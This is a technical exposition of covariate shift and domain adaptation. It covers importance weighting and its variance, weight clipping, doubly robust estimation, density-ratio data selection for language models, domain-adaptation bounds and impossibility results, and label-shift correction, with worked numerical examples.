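The classifier needs accurate probabilities, not just correct labels. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 lead to the same decision, but their odds are 99 and 999. In regions without training data, the odds should grow without limit.

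Sugiyama and colleagues compared the methods on nine benchmarks with between 7 and 21 input dimensions, using 100 training examples each time. They scaled the test errors so that unweighted fitting averaged 1. Weights computed by dividing one estimated density by the other gave 1.07, which was worse than ignoring the shift. KLIEP gave 0.94 and a logistic-regression classifier 1.06. Kernel mean matching gave between 0.98 and 1.20, depending on the kernel width. The gain from KLIEP was modest but consistent across the nine benchmarks, and errors varied considerably between repetitions.

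All these methods get worse when the distributions are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe a remedy by Rhodes and colleagues (2020), who build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions, estimate the density ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply these ratios together. For example, a ratio of a million becomes the product of six ratios of ten.

### Effective sample size

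Even perfect weights have a cost. Suppose $n$ independent outputs all have variance $\sigma^2$. Their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, the same as a plain average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w^2]}$$

outputs. This is the effective sample size. The approximation holds for large $n$ because density ratios average 1 under the training distribution. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove the corresponding limit for the share $n_{\text{eff}}/n$.

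In the example, the weights are 1/9 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w^2] = 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{81} + 0.1 \times 81 \approx 8.1$$

The effective sample size is $n/8.1$, so a thousand training examples count as about 123, not many more than the hundred or so at $x=2$. The formula is only a rule of thumb for model fitting, where the variance of the weight times the loss matters instead.

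Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that adding input features cannot raise the limiting share. Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with unit variance and the target shifts each mean by half a standard deviation. Each feature then multiplies $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ by $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28. The effective sample size of 1,000 examples is about 779 with one feature, 82 with ten, and 7 with twenty. The ratio between two policies similarly grows more variable as a response gets longer.

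### When weighting fails with known weights

In 2010 Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned this into a guarantee. They assume that the weights are known, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that a fixed function of the input determines the output. If $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w^2]$ is finite, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model $f$ in the class satisfies

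$$R_{P^*}(f) \leq \hat R_w(f) + 2^{5/4}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w^2]}\left(\frac{p\log(2en/p) + \log(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8}$$

Here $\hat R_w$ is the weighted average loss on the training sample, and $p$ is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. The weights may be unbounded. If they are bounded and the class is finite, the main error term shrinks like $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w^2]/n}$, as it would for $n_{\text{eff}}$ unweighted examples. The dependence on $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w^2]$ cannot be avoided in general, because a lower bound of the same form holds for some classes. For these, the weighted risk differs from the true risk by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w^2]-1)/4n}$ with some fixed, though small, probability.

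Their experiment shows what happens when the second moment is infinite. The inputs are points in a plane, labeled positive if they lie within 1 unit of the origin. Training points come from two Gaussian clusters, at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and target points from clusters at (0, 0) and (0, 2). The classifiers are straight lines that touch the unit circle. When the training clusters' standard deviation was 0.75 times that of the target clusters, importance weighting converged fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points and varied widely between runs.

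A one-dimensional calculation explains the difference. If both distributions are Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_0$ in training and $\sigma^*$ in the target, then

$$w(x)^2 P_0(x) = \frac{P^*(x)^2}{P_0(x)} \propto \exp\!\left[-x^2\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^{*2}} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\right)\right]$$

This has a finite integral only if the bracket is positive, which requires $\sigma_0/\sigma^* > \sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$. The condition doesn't depend on the means. A ratio of 0.75 just satisfies it, although the weights are still unbounded. At a ratio of 0.3, the second moment is infinite. The weighted loss still converges to the target risk with enough data, but a few extreme points can dominate any realistic sample.

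The failure is also hard to notice because the effective sample size computed from a sample is always finite and positive, and it may look large enough if the sample happens to contain no extreme points. Normalising the weights to sum to 1 doesn't help much. Cortes and colleagues show that when two Gaussians are far enough apart, one normalised weight will probably exceed the sum of all the others.

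### Clipped, flattened and relative weights

The usual remedies reduce variance by making the weights less extreme, but they add some bias. Clipping replaces $w$ with $\min(w, \theta)$ for some threshold $\theta$. The clipped risk is too low by $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\max(w-\theta, 0)\,\ell\,]$ on average, because clipping underweights the error on inputs that are much more common in the target distribution than in training. Shimodaira's exponent $\lambda$, from the previous section, flattens all the weights instead of only the largest.

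Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, change the denominator:

$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{P^*(x)}{\alpha P^*(x) + (1-\alpha)P_0(x)}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha < 1$$

This relative ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$, even where the ordinary ratio is unbounded. The least-squares method can estimate it directly, which is an advantage over clipping, which starts from an estimate of the full ratio and its errors. In tests with 300 points from each distribution, the estimates tended to improve as $\alpha$ rose, because the function being estimated became smoother. But the bias also grows with $\alpha$, since every weight would be 1 at $\alpha = 1$.

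The table below compares the remedies for the line $y=ax$ fitted to $y=x^2$ in the previous section. The last column gives the noise-free target error with unlimited data, so it measures only bias.

| Weights | At x = 1 | At x = 2 | 1,000 examples are worth | Slope | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.31 | 1.73 |
| Exponent λ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 360 | 1.80 | 0.21 |
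| Relative, α = 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 360 | 1.80 | 0.21 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.11 | 3 | 176 | 1.92 | 0.11 |
| Full | 0.11 | 9 | 123 | 1.97 | 0.10 |

The flattened and relative weights give the same fit because both weight $x=2$ nine times as heavily as $x=1$. With more than two inputs, the fits would generally differ.

In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made performance worse. They expect clipping to be less useful when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. Their alternative sorts the weights into groups of equal size and replaces each weight with its group's average. With the number of groups chosen by cross-validation, this method converged faster than using the full weights. Clipping does improve the bound in the kernel results of Feng and colleagues. Their threshold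 rises with the sample size, so the bias shrinks as data accumulate.

Each of these methods has a setting to choose. Weighted cross-validation, from Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, is the natural tool for this, but it is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased when the weights are estimated or clipped. It also can't choose between ratio estimators, because it needs the weights to compute a score.

The variance added by density ratios also affects estimates of the weighted risk. Kimura and Hino cite 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which these estimates consistently fell below the true error. An unbiased estimate can behave like this if most samples miss the rare cases with large weights and a few very high estimates bring the average back up.

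### Adding a regression model

Doubly robust estimation uses a second source of information about the target. Kato and colleagues applied it to covariate shift in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023). A simple case is estimating the target's average output, which is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.7$ in the two-input example. If the estimated weight at $x=2$ is 8 instead of 9, the weighted average of the training outputs is 3.3, which is 0.4 too low. If a preliminary regression model also predicts 3 at $x=2$ instead of 4, averaging its predictions over the target inputs gives 2.8, which is 0.9 too low.

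The doubly robust estimate starts from 2.8 and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors on the training data, $0.1 \times 8 \times (4-3) = 0.8$. The result is 3.6, which is 0.1 too low. This error is the product of the error in the weight, the error in the prediction, and the training probability, $1 \times 1 \times 0.1$. It would be zero if either the weight or the prediction were right.

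For fitting a model $f$ with squared loss, the same construction gives

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n^*}\sum_j \big(\hat f_0(x_j^*) - f(x_j^*)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\Big[\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 - \big(\hat f_0(x_i) - f(x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\hat f_0$ is the preliminary regression and the $x_j^*$ are target inputs. Kato and colleagues described how the estimator behaves as the sample grows without limit. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) adds bounds for finite samples. The leading bias is at most four times the product of the ratio's error and the regression's error. If each shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, the product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

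The 2026 bounds, however, assume that the model class contains the true regression function, so they don't cover the misspecified models for which weights matter most. Ge and colleagues had already shown that unweighted maximum likelihood is close to the best possible for parametric models that meet this assumption.

### Estimating the ratio in fewer dimensions

A weight corrects for every difference between the training and target inputs, including differences that have nothing to do with the output. If the target photographs are brighter and brightness doesn't affect the label, correcting for brightness adds variance without improving accuracy.

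Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, train a network to compress each input into a few numbers that retain what is relevant to the label. They then use a classifier to estimate the density ratio between the compressed training and target inputs, and fit a model using that ratio to weight the training examples. If the compression loses nothing relevant, each new weight is the average of the full weights of all inputs that share a compressed form, which leaves the target risk unchanged and lowers the variance.

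They calculate the reduction in error exactly for a simple model in which one feature matters and the rest are irrelevant. An irrelevant feature whose density tilts by an amount $\tau$ between training and target multiplies the leading error of full-input weighting by $1 + \tau^2/3$. Twenty such features with $\tau = 0.9$ multiply it by about 119. Weighting on the compressed input avoids this entire increase.

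Estimating the ratio also gets easier in fewer dimensions. For functions of the same smoothness $\beta$, the error bound shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ in $d$ dimensions, ignoring logarithms. With $\beta = 2$, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data in 5 dimensions and about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ times as much in 100.

The method was the most accurate of four variants on all six datasets that Jiao and colleagues tried. On one synthetic dataset it scored 91.1%, against 84.8% for the same compression without weights and 81.6% with full-input weights, so using full-input weights was less accurate than using none. These experiments used flattened weights, which the theory does not cover.

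The results were much weaker when the network started from features pretrained on a large image collection. On a task that used photographs from three sources for training and a fourth as the target, unweighted training scored 95.8%, 87.5%, 100% and 91.5% across the four choices of target, while the weighted method scored 85.9%, 76.9%, 83.4% and 100%. Compression can also discard relevant information. The same compressed input can then correspond to different outputs in the training and target data, which turns a covariate shift into a conditional output shift.

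### Choosing text by density ratio

People who build language models usually have far more text than they can train on, so they use density ratios to choose documents. In 2010 Robert Moore and William Lewis scored text with two small language models, one trained on target text and one on the general pool. The cross-entropy of a text is its negative log-probability divided by its length $T$, so the difference between the two scores is

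$$H^*(x) - H_0(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{P^*(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

Moore–Lewis selection scores each text by its negative log density ratio per word. It keeps the texts with the lowest scores, which have the highest ratios per word.

Keeping the highest-scoring texts does not reproduce the target distribution. If the target is half news and half poetry but news is easier to recognise, the selection may contain almost no poetry. The filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a similar problem. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books and Wikipedia from web pages and kept pages that scored above a threshold, with random noise in the threshold to add variety. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, point out that this method does not guarantee that the selected pages will follow any particular distribution.

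Their method, DSIR, samples documents with probabilities proportional to their density ratios. Ratios between whole texts are too hard to estimate, so DSIR reduces each document to counts of its single words and adjacent word pairs, which a hash function sorts into 10,000 buckets. It then estimates how often each bucket occurs in the target text and in the pool. Treating the counts as independent draws, the log ratio for a document is

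$$\log w = \sum_{j} z_j \log\frac{\gamma_j^*}{\gamma_j^0}$$

where $z_j$ is the document's count in bucket $j$ and the $\gamma_j$ are the bucket's frequencies in target and pool.

These weights can be enormous. A 128-word document has 255 words and adjacent word pairs, and if each is 5% more frequent in the target, the weight is about 250,000. DSIR uses the weights to draw a fixed number of documents without replacement, rather than to multiply a loss, so no document can appear twice. It does this by adding random Gumbel noise to each document's log weight and keeping the documents with the highest totals. Without the noise, this would be a form of Moore–Lewis selection.

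Xie and colleagues tested DSIR on The Pile, a public text collection that they divided into 1.6 billion pieces. Selecting 100 million documents took 4.5 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. They first continued pretraining RoBERTa, a language model, on text selected for each of eight classification tasks. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.6 with randomly selected text, 82.9 with the GPT-3 filter, 83.5 with text chosen by experts and 83.8 with DSIR. Taking the classifier's highest-scoring text without adding noise gave 83.7, so resampling had hardly any advantage when the target was narrow.

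The differences were larger for general models trained from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target. Average accuracy on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 80.3% for random selection, 79.9% for the GPT-3 filter and 82.3% for DSIR. Selecting the examples with the highest DSIR weights, without adding noise, gave 81.4%. Most of the gap between the two DSIR versions came from two of the eight tasks, and the version without noise was slightly ahead on four.

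In this setting, dividing two estimated distributions worked better than using a classifier. When Xie and colleagues replaced the bucket frequencies with a classifier's odds, the average F1 score fell from 83.8 to 83.2. This result seems to contradict the earlier experiments, but Yamada and colleagues had noted that separate density estimates can work when a good parametric model is available. Bucket frequencies are a crude model of text but easy to estimate from a huge pool.

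The choice of target text mattered more than the estimator. Using text selected for the least suitable of the other tasks lowered F1 by 6% on average and 30% in the worst case.

Filtering by classifier remains common. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the current form, which keeps the chosen fraction of a web crawl that a classifier rates most similar to a high-quality set. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFiltering*, explain that using a large language model to judge billions of documents would not scale. Because the odds rise with the classifier's probability, an accurate classifier ranks documents in the same order as the density ratio, whatever the sample sizes, but the filter treats all documents above the cut-off alike.

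### Reweighting fine-tuning data by gradients

Wu's survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists distribution mismatch among the defects of language-model data and treats selection and reweighting as separate kinds of remedy, though selection is reweighting with weights of 0 and 1. *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) uses both in supervised fine-tuning, with a large mixed training set and a few target examples that include responses. Instead of a density ratio, it uses gradients, the directions in which examples would move the model's parameters.

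At each training step, the method takes a pool of candidates four times the size of a batch. It picks one at a time, always choosing the candidate whose gradient best fits the part of the target gradient that the previous picks have not covered. It then finds weights $v_i$ for the chosen examples by solving

$$\min_{v \geq 0}\ \Big\|\,g^* - A\Big(\sum_i v_i\, g_i\Big)\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i v_i^2$$

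where $g^*$ is the average gradient of the target examples, the $g_i$ are the gradients of the chosen examples, and $A$ is the rescaling that the optimiser applies to their weighted sum before it updates the model. This closely resembles kernel mean matching, with gradients in place of similarity functions. The last term penalises large weights, much as a small effective sample size would. Unlike a density ratio over inputs, the weights also depend on the responses, and they change as the model learns.

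Limited to 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples, the method raised the F1 score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 48.7 on questions in 11 languages. Fine-tuning without selection reached 38.7. The best method that only selected examples reached 47.2, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On a broad test of academic knowledge, a smaller Qwen model did slightly better without selection, 46.6% against 46.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training mixture, which already resembled that target.

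Training was again sensitive to how the weights were handled. When Wang and colleagues allowed negative weights, training diverged within a few hundred steps. When they left out the optimiser's rescaling, adding weights to the selected examples lowered the final F1 score from 47.0 to 45.7 and made it vary almost four times as much between runs.

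## Unseen regions and changed answers: what reweighting inputs cannot repair, from 2006

Reweighting can't make up for inputs that never occur in training. If the right output for an input has changed, giving that input more weight makes the model fit the old output more closely. Theorists study both problems as domain adaptation, in which the learner has labelled training data but only unlabelled inputs from the target.

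### A bound with three terms

In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues bounded the target error of a yes/no classifier without using density ratios. They assumed that the same labelling rule holds in both distributions. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) drops this assumption. Leaving out sampling error, every classifier $f$ in a chosen class satisfies

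$$R_{P^*}(f) \leq R_{P_0}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_0, P^*) + \lambda$$

The divergence $d$ compares how often two classifiers from the class disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of training error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach.

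Let $g$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. On the target, $f$ can only be wrong where $g$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on target inputs at most $d/2$ more often than on training inputs, and they disagree on training inputs only where at least one of them is wrong. So the target error of $f$ is at most its training error, plus $d/2$, plus the errors of $g$ on the training and target distributions, which sum to $\lambda$.

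Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate $d$, but estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels. As with density ratios, the estimate of $d$ comes from a classifier fit to distinguish training inputs from target inputs. The value of $d$ ranges from 0, when the best classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it is never wrong.

Support mismatch mainly affects the divergence $d$. If two classifiers disagree only in a region absent from the training distribution, $d$ is at least twice the region's target probability. Conditional output shift mainly affects $\lambda$. If the inputs stay the same but every label is swapped, any classifier's training and target errors add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1. However, ordinary covariate shift also raises $d$, and $\lambda$ can be large without any output shift if the class is too limited to fit both distributions at once.

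A small divergence between the training and target distributions does not ensure a low error on the target. The 2006 experiments adapted a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on from financial news to biomedical abstracts. Randomly compressing its three million features to 200 cut the estimated divergence from 1.80 to 0.22, but raised the error on the abstracts from 25% to 56%, because the compression also lost much of the information needed for labelling. Features built from patterns common to both kinds of text gave a similar divergence, 0.21, but an error of 22%.

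Ben-David and colleagues knew in 2006 that $\lambda$ could be large even when some classifier fits the training distribution perfectly. They believed this would not happen in realistic problems if the class was rich enough.

### A perfect threshold that fails

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) contains an example of this. A version with round numbers has 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0 to 1,999. The target distribution is uniform over the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. The training distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0. Each classifier has a threshold and predicts 1 to the left of it and 0 at or to the right of it.

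Covariate shift holds because the same rule (even points are 1, odd points are 0) labels both distributions. Two thresholds disagree only on the points between them, and the numbers of odd and even points in any such stretch differ by at most one in a thousand, so the divergence is tiny ($d = 0.002$). Each distribution also has a perfect threshold, at the far left for training and at the far right for the target.

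But a threshold with no training error can't lie to the right of point 1, so it predicts 0 for every even point except possibly point 0, and its target error is at least 99.9%. The bound still holds, since $\lambda$ is 0.999 and its three terms add up to $0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1$. Without target labels, however, nobody would know that $\lambda$ was so large.

The example also shows that the terms match the mechanisms only loosely. The divergence is almost zero even though the supports don't overlap at all, and $\lambda$ is almost 1 even though no input has two conflicting labels.

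A richer class or a better algorithm would not help. A second target could have the same even points, all labelled 0. The training data and the unlabelled target inputs would be identical for both targets, so a learner could not distinguish them. Any prediction that is right for one target is wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to 1. Ben-David and colleagues use this argument to prove that for any learner and any sample sizes, one of the two targets gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

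Covariate shift and a small divergence are therefore not enough. A second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ are not enough either. By the bound, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, even without assuming covariate shift.

Ben-David and colleagues argue that the result would still hold if the supports overlapped, with every missing point given a very small probability. Suppose one training example in a million is an even point with its correct label, so the density ratio there is about a million. A weighted fit would find the right threshold with unlimited data, but a sample of 10,000 would almost always miss the even points, and for any larger sample we could choose a smaller probability. Equal supports alone therefore give no guarantee at any fixed sample size.

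### When reweighting makes matters worse

Reweighting can also fail when the training inputs cover the target region well. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else, while target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. If the model predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, the best unweighted threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies only the training inputs above 0.9. Weighting by density ratios gives zero weight to inputs below 0.9, so the best threshold moves to 1 and the model predicts 1 throughout the target region.

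Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels match the training labels there, but raises it from 0% to 100% if the target labels are all 0. The learner again has the same data in both cases. The second case is a conditional output shift, which violates the assumption behind the weights, but the learner could not detect this from any amount of unlabelled data.

Ben-David and colleagues used these examples to challenge a method from *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009). The method weights the training inputs to bring them as close as possible to the target inputs, in the hope that reducing the divergence between them will also reduce the target error. In the second example, reducing the divergence increases the target error.

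### What restores a guarantee

One remedy under covariate shift is a limit on the density ratio. As with kernel methods, the largest ratio caps how many times higher the target risk can be than the training risk. If the largest ratio is 5, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of training cases is wrong on at most 5% of target cases, but if it is a million, the cap for that classifier is above 100% and therefore useless.

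Even under strong assumptions, a learner may need a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the total sample a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if the labelling rule is the same in both distributions and a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. In some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easier to obtain.

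Another option is to assume that the right output changes smoothly with the input. In the example with 2,000 points, the probability of label 1 jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbours 0.0005 apart. If it could change by at most 10 per unit of distance, it would differ by no more than 0.005 between neighbours, and we could learn a lot about the even points from the odd ones. *Domain adaptation: can quantity compensate for quality?* (2014) shows that, under specific assumptions, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on a large enough unrepresentative sample can do as well as one trained on target data.

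Chen and Xia, who pointed out that output shift is undefined outside the shared support, also assume smoothness, but of the model and the loss. They pair training inputs with nearby target inputs and measure how much the outputs differ within each pair. If neither the model nor the loss changes too steeply, the increase in risk is at most a multiple of the average distance between paired inputs plus a multiple of the average difference between their outputs. In the threshold example, every possible pair has one output of 0 and one of 1, so the measured output shift is 1, the maximum. Computing this shift requires labels from both the training and target data.

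Training can also include a few labelled target examples. In the 2010 theory, the learner minimises $\alpha$ times its error on labelled target examples plus $1-\alpha$ times its error on training examples. Apart from sampling error, this mixture differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(d/2 + \lambda)$. In the threshold example, $d/2 + \lambda$ is 1, so $\alpha = 0.9$ limits the difference to 0.1. A higher $\alpha$ reduces this limit but gives more weight to the target sample, which is small and therefore noisy. In tests on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than training on either set alone or giving every example equal weight.

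### When label frequencies change

Some changes in $P(y \mid x)$ are regular enough to correct without target labels. In label shift, the frequencies of the outputs change, but the distribution of inputs for each output, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than at another but causes the same symptoms at both.

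By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

so a change in $P(y)$ generally changes the right prediction for the same input. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. In training, 10% of people are ill. The chance of illness after a positive test is then $0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 31\%$. If 30% of people in the target are ill, it is $0.24/(0.24 + 0.14) = 63\%$. The best guess for a person with a positive test has changed from healthy to ill.

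Weighting by input frequency would not correct this. Positive tests rise from 26% of people to 38%, so each would get a weight of 1.46, but ill and healthy people with a positive test would get the same weight, and the estimated chance of illness would stay at 31%. The right weight depends on the output alone:

$$w(y) = \frac{P^*(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

This is $0.3/0.1 = 3$ for ill people and $0.7/0.9 = 0.78$ for healthy people.

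Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate these weights from the predictions of any existing classifier. On labelled training data, they measure how often each combination of prediction $i$ and true label $j$ occurs, which gives a confusion matrix $C_{ij}$. They then count the predictions on unlabelled target inputs and solve

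$$P^*(\text{prediction } i) = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w(j)$$

If the classifier just repeats the test result, the equations are $0.08\,w_{\text{ill}} + 0.18\,w_{\text{healthy}} = 0.38$ and $0.02\,w_{\text{ill}} + 0.72\,w_{\text{healthy}} = 0.62$. The solution is again $w_{\text{ill}} = 3$ and $w_{\text{healthy}} = 0.78$. We can use these weights to retrain the model, or we can multiply its predicted probabilities by them and rescale to add up to 1. The second method changes a predicted 31% chance of illness to 63%.

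The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as the matrix is invertible, but a weak classifier makes the estimate more sensitive to small errors. With the test above, an error of 1 percentage point in the share of positive results changes the estimated share of ill people by 1.7 points. If the test were positive for 52% of ill people and 48% of healthy people, the same error would change the estimate by 25 points.

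For continuous outputs, the weight is a function instead of a short list of numbers. Liu and Guo estimate it with kernels and prove the best possible rate under their assumptions. At a moderate level of smoothness, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

Label shift does little harm when the input makes the class obvious, because $P(y \mid x)$ is then close to 0 or 1 whatever the class frequencies are. This may explain a result in *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026). The largest change in class frequencies was roughly equivalent to going from equal thirds to 70%, 20% and 10%, and such changes lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. Moderate input noise lowered it by about 2 points.

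### One set of inputs, three answers

The label-shift correction depends on $P(x \mid y)$ staying the same. In the medical example, we observe only that positive tests in the target have risen from 26% to 38%. At least three changes would produce this rise.

| What changed | Chance of illness after a positive test |
|---|---|
| Frequency of positive tests only (covariate shift) | 31% |
| Frequency of the disease only (label shift) | 63% |
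| False positives among healthy people, from 20% to 33% | 21% |

The last row is an example of concept shift, the common name for a conditional output shift. $P(x \mid y)$ is not stable there, so the label-shift correction would move the estimate from 31% to 63% when the right answer is 21%. More unlabelled test results can't show which row is correct, but labels for a hundred people with positive tests probably would.

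Learning features that have the same distribution in training and target doesn't avoid the problem. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a case in which a network with such features and a low training error still fails on the target. They also proved that when label frequencies differ, matching the features forces up the sum of the training and target errors. For example, if 10% of people are ill in training and 30% in the target, a model with matched features still predicts "ill" equally often in both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 20%.

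### Splitting a drop in performance

With some labelled target data, we can estimate the three parts into which Cai and colleagues divide a performance drop. Let $r_0(x)$ and $r^*(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ under the training and target outputs, and let $S$ be the shared input distribution. Then

$$R_{P^*} - R_{P_0} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_0] - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[r_0]}_{\text{familiar hard inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r^* - r_0]}_{\text{changed outputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_S[r^*]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}$$

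Their preferred $S$ is proportional to $P_0(x)P^*(x)/(P_0(x)+P^*(x))$. They estimate averages over $S$ with the same kind of classifier that estimates density ratios, again correcting for the two sample sizes. Each training case gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from the target, and each target case gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from training. These probabilities never exceed 1, so the method avoids the huge weights that density ratios can produce.

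In the medical example, the best model in training predicts "healthy" for everyone. Under label shift, its error rises from 10% to 30%. Only the frequency of the disease has changed, yet the formula attributes 1.5 of the 20 percentage points to familiar hard inputs, 15.0 to changed outputs and 3.5 to rare inputs. Cai and colleagues note that the method also works with $y$ in place of $x$. The middle term is then zero, because the model is always wrong about ill people and always right about healthy people, and the changed label frequencies account for the whole increase in error. The share attributed to changed outputs therefore depends on which variables we hold fixed.

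Cai and colleagues tested the method on employment data with shifts they had partly constructed. When they left education out of the West Virginia records, the method attributed much of the drop in accuracy in Maryland to changed outputs, because people with identical records differed in education. Adding education to the model raised its Maryland accuracy from 61% to 70%. When they trained only on people aged 25 or under, most of the drop came from rare or unseen inputs, and collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, familiar but hard inputs accounted for more of the drop, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

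One network was designed to learn matching features for satellite images taken before 2013 and those taken from 2016 onwards. It reduced the loss due to differences in features but increased the loss due to changed outputs for the same features. Overall, it did no better on the newer images than ordinary training.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies a similar split to subgroups, since an average can hide a large drop for a small group. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) measures the shift itself instead of its effect on performance. One classifier uses only the input to predict whether a case comes from the training or target data, and another also uses the output. The score for output shift is how much information the second classifier gains from the output. On 202 pairs of datasets, this score separated output shifts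 from covariate shifts perfectly, while the best alternative had an AUC of 0.90 (1 is perfect). But when the supports don't overlap, the input alone identifies the source, so the score is zero. In the threshold example, it would therefore show no output shift, while Chen and Xia's measure is at its maximum.

### Which kind prevails in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied Cai and colleagues' method to five sets of census and traffic data. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of training and target distributions, mostly from different places. In 87.2% of these pairs, changed outputs accounted for over half the drop. The table shows seven settings from the study, known as WhyShift.

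| Data | Training → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from changed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
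| Income (constructed) | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

These figures are for large drops between places, and the two settings without a change of place look very different. Liu and colleagues suspect that the main cause is missing variables, such as education in the employment example. The census records also lack local wages and living costs, which affect whether someone in Puerto Rico earns over $50,000. Images and text usually contain most of what determines the label, so Liu and colleagues expect strong output shifts to be rarer there.

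The type of shift also affected model selection. In the constructed age shift, accuracy in training predicted accuracy in the target well across models and settings, with an $R^2$ of 0.84. For income in California and Puerto Rico, the $R^2$ was 0.19.

A 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues), extends the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Output shifts were still the most common kind. Methods designed to protect against the worst case within a range of possible distributions did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model family and settings mattered more than the range.

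*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) found similar evidence in experiments on human behaviour that researchers had repeated at several sites. Differences in participants' recorded characteristics could not explain the differences in results, but their size did help to estimate an upper limit on the likely size of the remaining shift. The threshold example shows that this empirical pattern can't hold in general.

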